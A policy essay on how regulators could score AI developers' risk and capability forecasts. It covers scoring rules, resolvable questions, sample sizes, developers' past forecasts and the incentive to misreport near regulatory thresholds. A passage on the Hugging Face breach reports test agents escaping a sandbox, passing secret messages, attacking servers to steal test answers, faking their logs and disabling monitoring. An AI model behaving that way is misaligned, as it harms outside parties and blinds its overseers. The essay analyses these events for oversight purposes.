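Some sensible-looking formulas fail this test. One is the linear score, which Petropoulos and colleagues mention and which people still use. It equals the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A developer that believes an event has a 40 percent chance of happening, and reports a probability of *r*, would expect to score 0.4*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*), or 0.6 − 0.2*r*, so its best report is zero. A regulator that adopted this rule would reward developers for exaggerating their confidence.

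The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone does not measure. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. A developer that gave every event a 40 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A second developer gave 70 percent to half of the events, of which 35 happened, and 10 percent to the other half, of which 5 happened. It is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.15, where lower is better, and its forecasts are far more useful to anyone deciding where to send inspectors.

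Raw Brier scores on different questions are not comparable. A forecaster who always gives the true probability averages 0.25 on coin flips and about 0.05 on events with a 5 percent chance (lower is better), so a developer could improve its average by answering easy questions. The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that the developer cares only about its score. A developer that cares what the regulator will do with the forecast may misstate it.

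### Small probabilities and ranges of dates

The Brier score works poorly for very small probabilities. If a disaster happens, a developer that had put the chance at 1 percent scores 0.98, and one that had put it at 0.01 percent scores 0.9998. Most people would want a larger gap between those two scores.

The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. If an event happens, a developer that gave it a 1 percent chance scores 4.6, and one that gave it a chance of one in ten thousand scores 9.2. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But it gives a developer much more reason not to understate a small risk. If a developer believes the risk is 1 percent and reports one in ten thousand, its expected Brier score rises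 by about 1 percent, while its expected logarithmic score rises by about 65 percent.

The drawback is that one surprise can outweigh a long record of good forecasts. A developer that reported a zero probability for an event that then happened would get an infinitely bad score, so a regulator would have to set a minimum probability that developers can report, such as one in a hundred thousand. Nervous staff might also report 2 percent when they believed 1 percent, to avoid a single terrible score.

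The EU's code of practice lets developers answer with a range of dates, and scoring a range takes a different formula. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the interval score, which is also proper. For an 80 percent range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome missed it. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer forecasts that its first model in a new tier of cyberattack capability will arrive between July and December 2027. If the model arrives in August, the score is 6, the width in months. If it arrives at the start of May, two months early, the score is 6 + 20, or 26. A developer that gave a two-year range to be safe would score 24 even if the model arrived within it.

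The multiplier is 10 for a range given with 80 percent confidence and 4 for one given with 50 percent confidence, so the European AI Office would have to ask signatories how confident they are in each range. It also could not finish scoring any forecast until the model arrived.

### When people see the formula

Proof that a scoring rule rewards honesty doesn't guarantee that people will report honestly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a version of the Brier score on students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student saw a red urn and a blue urn and read the probability that the experimenters had picked the red one. The students then had to report that probability, which required only repeating the number they had just read. They could win $8, and the Brier formula set their chance of winning.

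If the chance of red is 80 percent, a student who reports 80 percent would win 96 percent of the time when the urn is red and 36 percent when it is blue, or 84 percent overall. A student who reports 70 percent instead would win 91 percent of the time on red and 51 percent on blue, or 83 percent overall. Misreporting therefore lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which reduces the student's expected winnings by about 8 cents.

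The experimenters told every student that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. They also showed one group of about 60 exactly how each report changed the odds. That group gave a false number 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent in a group of 60 that did not see the odds. When the true probability was not 50 percent, the gap widened to 52.8 percent against 20.3 percent. Students who saw the odds and gave a false number tended to move it towards 50 percent. One explained that reporting 50 percent gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

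Two further groups help explain this. Danz and colleagues gave one group a calculator for the overall chance of winning, which removed the drift towards the middle but left many false reports. The other group began without the odds and learned them gradually from feedback. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

The experiment's exact percentages probably won't carry over to AI developers, which have more than $8 at stake and can hire statisticians. But the arithmetic still applies, because the expected penalty for misreporting, (*r* − *p*)², is tiny when *r* is close to *p*. A 10-point misreport adds only 0.01, and even a weak outside motive can outweigh that. As in the experiment, a regulator could begin its instructions by saying that honest reports score best. It could put the formula in an annex, since it could hardly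 keep the formula secret if a fine depended on it.

### Writing a question that resolves

Scoring a forecast also requires an outcome that everyone accepts. The rules developers work under seldom provide one. California, for example, collects summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but no event could prove those summaries wrong.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck argues that forecasts should be as exact as the contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, two markets where people bet on future events. He gives a template and fills it in for a biological disaster. The condition is that OpenAI offers general access to a future GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the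 world by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

The template has no field for a judge, but this example needs one because two experts could agree on the number of deaths and still disagree about whether GPT-7 was a substantial cause. The table below adds a judge and rewrites the Californian duty as a question about a model that a developer uses internally.

| Part | Possible wording | Why the question needs it |
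|---|---|---|
| Condition | The developer runs the model internally on at least 30 days between January and March 2027 | If the developer shelves the model, the question is void |
| Outcome | An agent running on the model enters an outsider's computer system without permission | "Loss of control" means different things to different people |
| Severity | The agent reads private data or runs code there | This excludes a failed login |
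| Date | The entry happens by March 31; the judge may use evidence found by September 30 | Companies may discover a breach months later |
| Judge | An investigator whom the state appoints and who can read the developer's logs | Otherwise the developer grades itself |

Capability questions need the same care. A bad one would be "Will our next model be able to carry out serious cyberattacks in the near future?" The developer could later argue about what "able", "serious" and "near" mean, and it might not have decided which model is next.

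A good question would be, "What is the probability that a model this developer finishes training by September 30, 2027, released or not, will solve at least 60 of the 100 tasks in the January 2027 version of a named hacking test?" A named outside laboratory gives the model one attempt at each task, with a $50 computing budget and no human help, and publishes the result by December 31.

The limit on attempts matters because a model that solves a task 30 percent of the time will solve it at least once in ten tries 97 percent of the time, so two honest testers who allowed different numbers of attempts could report very different scores for the same model. Fixing the version of the test stops anyone from making it harder or easier after the forecast. The laboratory would also have to keep the tasks private, because a developer could otherwise train the model on them, or train it to fail them.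 The regulator wants to know the danger of a cyberattack. Sixty solved tasks are only evidence about that danger, and somebody still has to judge how strong the evidence is.

A conditional forecast may never be scored if people act on it. For example, a developer might forecast a 30 percent chance of a breach if it uses a model without new safeguards, then add the safeguards because the forecast is alarming. The condition is then not met, so nobody scores the forecast. Petropoulos and colleagues use the term "prophet dilemma" for the general problem that people act on a forecast and their actions change the outcome. If developers and regulators respond sensibly to alarming forecasts, most of the forecasts that are scored will be reassuring ones.

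### How many events a regulator needs

Suppose a developer reports a 5 percent chance for each of a long series of similar events, and the true rate is 10 percent. A regulator wants no more than a 5 percent risk of wrongly accusing an honest developer, and an 80 percent chance of catching this one. These are ordinary statistical standards. If *a* is the reported rate and *b* the true one, the number of independent events it needs is roughly

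[1.645 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.84 × √(*b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*b* − *a*)².

If a developer forecasts a 5 percent chance for each event, a regulator needs about 150 events, or (0.359 + 0.252)² ÷ 0.05², to distinguish that rate from 10 percent. The regulator would expect 7 or 8 of them to happen if the developer was right and 15 if the true rate was 10 percent. If it objected whenever 13 or more happened, it would wrongly accuse an honest developer about 4 percent of the time and miss about a quarter of the developers whose true rate was 10 percent.

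It takes about 800 events to detect that a developer reported a 1 percent probability when the true rate was 2 percent, but about 30 if it reported 20 percent and the true rate was 40 percent. Scoring works best for large errors and for events that are neither rare nor certain.

The AI Office might receive about twenty timelines a year. Even if all of them were 5 percent forecasts, it would need seven and a half years to collect 150 and 40 years to collect 800.

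The events must also be independent, which AI incidents often won't be. If hundreds of agents escape a testing system through the same flaw, the regulator has learned about only one flaw. Two developers that rely on the same software could suffer the same failure in the same week.

There is no such sample for catastrophes, the harms an AI regulator worries about most. If ten years pass without one, the regulator can rule out only an annual chance above about 26 percent at the same 5 percent standard. Bank regulators, by contrast, can compare estimates of daily trading losses with about 250 new results a year.

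### Frequent events as a substitute

The usual answer is to score developers' forecasts of things that happen often and hope that the scores indicate how well they forecast rare events. Abaluck suggests forecasting release dates, the results of unreleased models on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), security incidents short of disaster, signs that a model can copy itself, and the results of tests of whether a model can persuade people to do something costly. Under the proposal, AI models with access to the developers' code and research notes would make the forecasts, but a regulator could put the same questions to the developers.

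One of Abaluck's examples is close to what regulators worry about because it bears directly on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network roughly 52 times when asked to make it faster, while a skilled human sped it up 4 times. Abaluck asks how much later models could speed up the training of larger systems, and whether anyone could forecast this. A developer's staff could give a probability for each new result before the test, and they would soon have a forecasting record on this question.

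Developers have more control over some of these events than others. A company that forecasts a release in June can make the forecast come true by releasing the model then, even if it isn't ready. It has less control over a benchmark result if somebody else runs the test, and even less over whether its agents break into other people's computers. A regulator should give the most weight to forecasts of events that the developer can't bring about itself.

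Critics can fairly object that skill at these questions may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. Forecasting next quarter's benchmark score mostly means extending a trend. Estimating the chance that someone uses a model to start an epidemic requires judging who would try, what else they would need and whether the safeguards would stop them. The objection also has a strategic version, which seems to me harder to answer.

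A developer could forecast honestly on a thousand low-stakes questions, earn a reputation for accuracy, and then use that reputation to make a slanted forecast believable on the one question where slanting it is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Abaluck accepts that the link between accuracy on ordinary events and accuracy on catastrophes needs testing. The test would check whether forecasters with inside information beat public forecasts on ordinary events, and then on events closer to disaster, such as biosecurity failures that hurt nobody. If accuracy declined as the events became more serious, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the forecasts about catastrophe. Steady accuracy would give the regulator some reassurance, though nobody could check whether it extended to catastrophes themselves.

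A bad forecasting record is more informative than a good one for judging a developer's estimates of rare disasters. If a developer repeatedly mispredicts its own models' test scores a month ahead, the regulator has strong reason to doubt its estimate that a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

### Who counts the incidents

Security incidents look like the best of these substitutes, because they are real harms or near harms and developers can't easily schedule them. But developers hold much of the evidence about them. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, shows how much that matters.

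In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a supposedly sealed environment. Agents running on the models exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

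California's incident law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local explained that the law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated. If California had scored a forecast by counting mandatory reports, it would have recorded no incident, even though hundreds of AI agents attacked another company that summer.

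*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. OpenAI proposed a narrow definition, covering conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise that outsider's confidential information.

The number of incidents is in dispute too. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If OpenAI had forecast 30 such incidents, the forecast would look accurate against the public count but too low by a factor of nearly three against the count alleged in the lawsuit. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that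 the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach.

In November, with the benefit of hindsight, the state's attorney general also called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). California had never required OpenAI to record, before the tests began, how likely it thought an escape was, so the court will have to infer from other evidence what the company foresaw.

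Even an honest developer may miscount its incidents. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their own activity logs. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone noted. Incidents also surface late. In early September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. A developer that improves its monitoring will find more incidents, which could make its earlier forecasts look worse than those of a rival that didn't look for them.

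GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the breach to argue for wider rules. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends that governments require developers to report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones. It also recommends rules on what data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what. All of these measures would help a regulator score forecasts. For example, near-miss reports would supply more events to score forecasts against, and preserved logs would let a judge, who could be the independent investigator, settle a question months later.

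The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, takes a different view of near misses, arguing that not every anomaly or false alarm belongs in a formal reporting system and that voluntary channels are generally better for finding and analysing the minor ones. Voluntary channels may be better for helping engineers learn from each other, but they are a bad basis for scoring because a developer could improve its apparent record by sharing less. The Forum has a stronger point about definitions, since a rule that counted every odd output would make the serious cases hard to find. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" was as of July 2025, so a regulator would have to include its own definition in each question.

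Outsiders will have trouble checking forecasts against outcomes in California. Incident reports, like the risk summaries, are closed to records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will start producing its own report on incidents. Until then, forecasts are easiest to settle when someone other than the developer can observe the outcome, such as a test that an outside laboratory runs or a break-in that the victim detects on its own servers.

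## How accurate developers' forecasts have been

Since early 2025, developers have tended to expect AI to change ordinary work sooner than it did and to make discoveries later than it did. OpenAI's warnings about dangerous capabilities came true within months, by the company's own assessment.

The table lists eight forecasts, starting with the two that a developer sent to a government. The overall success rate depends on which forecasts are included, so the individual cases are more informative. None of the forecasts came with a probability.

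| Forecast | When and to whom | Outcome by December 2026 | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | March 2025, White House science office | Not met; still open | No official judge |
| Anthropic: by 2027, training one top model will take about five gigawatts | March 2025, White House science office | Open | No official judge |
| OpenAI: coming models will reach its "High" level in biology | June 2025, public | OpenAI treated a model as High in July 2025 | OpenAI |
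| OpenAI: new models could reach "High" in cybersecurity | December 2025, public | OpenAI treated a model as High in February 2026 | OpenAI |
| Amodei: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | March 2025, public interview | Late | Outsiders graded it a miss; Amodei called it true |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Autumn 2025, public | Met, according to OpenAI | OpenAI |
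| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Restated September 2026, public | Open | No judge named |
| OpenAI: very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | November 2025, public | Too slow | No official judge |

### What Anthropic told the White House

In early 2025 the White House science office asked for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) answered on March 6 that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a public post about the submission, Anthropic made a stronger claim: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The version sent to officials can hardly turn out false, because even if powerful AI arrives in 2035, Anthropic could still argue that it might have come in 2027.

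Anthropic defined powerful AI by four properties. It would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, and could use every interface available to a person doing digital work. It would reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks, as a very capable employee would. It would also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

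Today's systems meet parts of this definition. Agents can operate a browser, a mouse and a keyboard, and AI has proved theorems that leading mathematicians had failed to prove. AI does less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 35 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The property about equipment is hard to grade because Anthropic did not specify how well an AI must run a laboratory.

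Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set a clearer test in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. Redwood took powerful AI to mean systems that could do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work of most individual companies and labs, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will count Anthropic's forecast as false. It gave the forecast around a 6 percent chance of coming true. Anthropic had given no probability, so Redwood assumed the company meant about 50 percent.

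Redwood also worked out which milestones should come first if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. By March 2026, AI would succeed at most engineering tasks that take a person a day. By September, it would succeed at most tasks that take many months. OpenAI is a different company and its researchers choose which tasks to delegate, but its 35 percent in October falls far short of even the March milestone.

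The forecast therefore looks too early, though about seven months remain until Redwood's deadline, or a year under the wording sent to the White House. In METR's original measurements, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months. Seven more months at that pace would multiply that length by about 3.4, far too little to turn a day's work into many months' work. The pace could rise if AI speeds up research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

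Anthropic's other forecast to the White House was much easier to check because it concerned a physical quantity that utilities record. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The only real ambiguity is whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. The projection also supported Anthropic's request that the government set a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. It could still be right, but that interest gave officials a reason to ask for the calculation behind it.

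### Warnings about biology and hacking

In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach the High level of its Preparedness Framework in biology, which roughly means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in that area.

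Both warnings look accurate, but OpenAI determined the outcome itself by choosing whether to apply the High label. In each case it described the label as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Such a forecast can come true because a cautious developer applies the label early, or fail because a careless one never applies it. These warnings are more believable because they create work for OpenAI, which must add safeguards when it rates a model High.

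The warnings also came very late. One or two months before a release, a developer may already be testing the model, so the warning is closer to advance notice than to a forecast. The next step, from High to Critical, was more important for a regulator to know about. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have Critical cyber capabilities, the level above High. OpenAI disclosed this a month later in *Research acceleration* (2026). The signs of Critical capability came only six months after the first High rating in cybersecurity.

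### The share of code written by AI

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He did not specify whose code he meant or whether single-use scripts counted.

About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

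Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the forecast that October. Redwood gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by considering only Anthropic's code, and counted the lines merged into the company's shared codebase. Drawing partly on private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI wrote about half of those lines, and concluded that the forecast had failed. If one-off scripts counted too, the share might be closer to 90 percent. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave the prediction an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. These estimates, made at around the same time, ranged from 20 percent to nearly 90 percent depending on which code was counted.

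Redwood guessed that the real date would be 9 to 15 months after the forecast, or between December 2025 and June 2026. That seems to have been about right. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, announced that AI was writing all of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). He was describing only his own work, but by September Anthropic was merging more than 30,000 code changes a day, up from about 2,500 in May (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026, *The Wire*), and it is very unlikely that people wrote most of those.

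Being several months late is a small error in a technology forecast. Redwood read Amodei as implying about a 65 percent chance of success within six months, and a calibrated forecaster is wrong about one in three times at that level of confidence. Redwood was more concerned that Amodei did not plainly admit he had missed. Regulators should share that concern, because a developer that counts its wrong forecasts as correct has no reason to correct its next one.

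### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, it reported that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition does not include a success rate, so a system that finished one three-day task in five could arguably qualify, as could one that finished nearly all of them. OpenAI published evidence of improvement. An AI classifier judged which of the tasks that OpenAI researchers had given to agents had succeeded, leaving out those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful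 four-to-eight-hour tasks.

That is consistent with the work of an intern, since interns need help, but it is weak evidence about tasks lasting several days, which are presumably harder. OpenAI may well have met its goal, but an outsider can't tell by how much, and a company that had fallen slightly short could have written much the same announcement.

As with Anthropic's roadmap goals, meeting the target partly reflects effort. Target dates can still be useful to a regulator, who would want to know that a company was spending heavily to automate its own research by a particular month. The announcement also had a political use. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules over the same weekend, and evidence of fast progress strengthens the case for both.

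OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says the system would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI could define now what would count as meeting this goal by naming a set of research problems, stating what share the system must solve and how much help people may give, and letting an outside laboratory run the test.

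### A success rate that developers could forecast

OpenAI has also published figures that would suit more frequent forecasts. On November 18 it estimated that in October its agents had completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

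A regulator could ask OpenAI in January for the probability that the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks will pass 60 percent in May 2027, seven months after the last measurement. If the rate rises by another 22 percentage points, it will reach 57 percent. If the odds (the ratio of successes to failures) grow by the same factor as before, it will reach 66 percent. Both methods are reasonable, but they give answers on opposite sides of 60 percent, so OpenAI's knowledge of its unreleased models would help. The regulator could score the forecast within months and then ask for another.

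The measure would first need to control for which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. If half the delegated tasks are easy, the success rate is 50 percent. If 70 percent are easy, it rises to 62 percent with no change in the agents. A developer that had forecast 60 percent could reach it this way, perhaps unintentionally. Using a fixed, private sample of tasks would prevent this, as long as someone replaced the sample when agents began to solve nearly all of it.

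Other developers' figures can't serve as a check yet. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The percentages are weighted by human working time and rely partly on Claude's own ratings. METR used yet another measure, the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, which it put at 1.9 times the historical rate.

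### Forecasts that were too slow

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. On October 6, 2026, it released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Still, the proof alone was far more than a very small discovery, and it came over a year before 2028.

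OpenAI's forecast for 2026 was literally correct, since a system that can make large discoveries can presumably make small ones. But it would have badly misled a government that used it for planning. OpenAI could have avoided this by giving a probability for each size of discovery, including the sizes it thought unlikely.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also moved a forecast to an earlier date. In 2025 he expected artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in five to ten years. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three. The new range ends in 2029, a year before the old one starts, although *The Wire* describes the new estimate as consistent with the near end of the old range. Nobody can yet say which estimate is more accurate.

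Forecasts that underestimate the pace of AI progress probably harm regulation more than those that overestimate it. If powerful AI is forecast for 2027 but arrives in 2029, officials will have prepared early and perhaps spent money they could have saved. If it arrives two years earlier than forecast, they may have no rules in place.

### Public ledgers

A few people outside the developers check AI forecasts against what happened. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of its 11 forecasts by September 4, one as correct and four as wrong. Three of the wrong forecasts came from heads of AI companies: Amodei on code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. The correct forecast, of a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from Eliezer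 Yudkowsky, a researcher who does not run an AI company.

The ledger's procedure is better than any developer's. Each entry has a grading rule, archived copies of the evidence and a dated history of changes to the verdict. Two AI models from different companies also check verdicts blind. One is Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, which is a potential conflict of interest because the ledger includes a forecast by Musk.

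But the grading rules can change what a forecast means. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that the technology would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. Under the ledger's rule, the forecast counted as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The ledger cites a 17.3 percent rise in their number between 2014 and 2023 and marks the forecast as missed. The rise shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but a hospital might employ more radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. The ledger also collects what it calls the loudest predictions, which are probably more extreme than those a company would write down for an official.

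The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publicly grades its own forecasts. It counts 33 of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial ones. The ledger's rate for the heads of AI companies is 20 percent. The State of AI Report chose its own questions, which may have been easier, so the gap doesn't show that it forecasts better than they do. Neither record gives probabilities, so nobody can check either for calibration.

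Publicly grading forecasts can also discourage developers from making them. Redwood worried that its criticism of Amodei would give companies a reason to avoid specific predictions, and it deliberately praised executives who make them. In November 2025, Anthropic was the only developer it knew of with an official date for AI this powerful. A company that never gives a date can't be proved wrong about it, and it will keep that advantage until a regulator asks every developer the same questions.

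## When the forecast itself triggers regulation

A regulator that collects forecasts will want to act on them, perhaps by delaying a release whenever a developer puts the chance of a dangerous result above a set level. A proper scoring rule then no longer guarantees honesty, because a developer may accept a slightly worse score to avoid a delay. Banks are similarly tempted to understate their own risk when a high estimate would require them to hold more capital.

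### Reporting just under the line

Suppose a developer believes there is a 30 percent chance that its next model will pass a particular hacking test. An outside laboratory will run the test whatever the regulator decides, so the forecast can be scored. Any developer that reports 20 percent or more must delay its release, which would cost this company $500 million. To encourage accuracy, the regulator fines every developer *k* × (*r* − *o*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *o* is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. This is the Brier score multiplied by a sum of money, *k*, so a developer that was completely wrong would pay *k*.

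A misreport raises the expected fine by *k*(*r* − *p*)², as derived for the Brier score. If the developer reports just under 20 percent, it understates its belief by 10 points, which adds 0.01*k* to its expected fine and saves it $500 million. It will report honestly only if *k* is more than $50 billion.

Honest developers would have to pay these fines too. With *k* at $50 billion, a developer that truthfully reported 30 percent would expect to pay 0.3 × 0.7 × $50 billion, or $10.5 billion, which is 21 times the cost of the delay. The regulator could return the money through a fixed payment to everyone who files a forecast. This would not change developers' incentives, because the payment does not depend on what they report, but it seems very unlikely that a legislature would vote for it.

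The problem gets worse for developers closer to the threshold, because they can avoid the delay with a smaller lie.

| What the developer believes | Understatement that avoids the delay | Smallest *k* that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 30 points | $5.6 billion |
| 30 percent | 10 points | $50 billion |
| 25 percent | 5 points | $200 billion |
| 21 percent | 1 point | $5 trillion |

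As a developer's belief approaches 20 percent, the required *k* grows without limit. So whatever *k* the regulator chooses, some developers' reports will bunch just below the line. These developers' beliefs span a range √($500 million ÷ *k*) wide. If *k* is $5 billion, every developer whose belief is between 20 and about 52 percent reports just under 20. If *k* were instead equal to the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion, the range would run from 20 to about 78 percent.

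Bunching leaves a visible pattern, with many reports just under the threshold and a gap just above it. A regulator with hundreds of forecasts could spot this before any of them resolved, but one with twenty a year probably couldn't. A single report can't reveal bunching. Anthropic, for example, estimated a speed-up just under a factor of 2 when its threshold was 2. That is consistent with bunching, but an honest company whose true figure was 1.9 would have reported the same thing.

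### Compensating the developer

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) uses payments to address this problem. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes scoring the forecaster's accuracy in the usual way, then deducting whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, so that only the accuracy score affects the forecaster's incentives. He proved that every payment rule that makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy has this form.

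In the AI example, the regulator could pay $500 million to each developer it delays, or charge $500 million to each developer it doesn't delay. Either way, the developer is equally well off whether or not it is delayed, so even a small fine for inaccuracy will make it report exactly what it believes. Which version works depends on whether developers can refuse to forecast. If they can, and could expect to avoid the delay by staying silent, the regulator has to pay, and Boutilier shows that the payment must cover the whole loss from the delay. If the law compels them to forecast, the regulator can charge instead.

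The fine in the earlier example of a 30 percent threshold was a cruder version of the same idea. Here the regulator would fine a developer $2.5 billion, five times the cost of the delay, if it reported under 20 percent and its model then passed the test. This fine deters underreporting even when a developer's estimate is barely above the threshold, which no Brier fine can do, because it falls only on developers that reported a figure below the threshold. But it reveals only which side of the threshold a developer's estimate is on.

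All of these schemes depend on the regulator knowing the $500 million figure. If the regulator pays only $400 million, the developer still has a $100 million reason to understate, and *k* must exceed $10 billion to keep a developer that believes 30 percent honest. If the regulator pays $600 million, safe developers have a reason to exaggerate. One that believed 15 percent would report 20 to collect the surplus unless *k* exceeded $40 billion. Boutilier showed that if the regulator can place the developer's gain or loss from each decision within a range $100 million wide, a lie can gain the developer at most $200 million. That limit falls to $100 million if the regulator consistently uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint.

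He was also somewhat reassured that the lies cluster around the threshold, where the regulator should be nearly indifferent between acting and not acting, so a wrong decision does little harm. This is reassuring if the cluster is a few points wide, but not if developers whose honest forecast is 50 percent report 19 percent.

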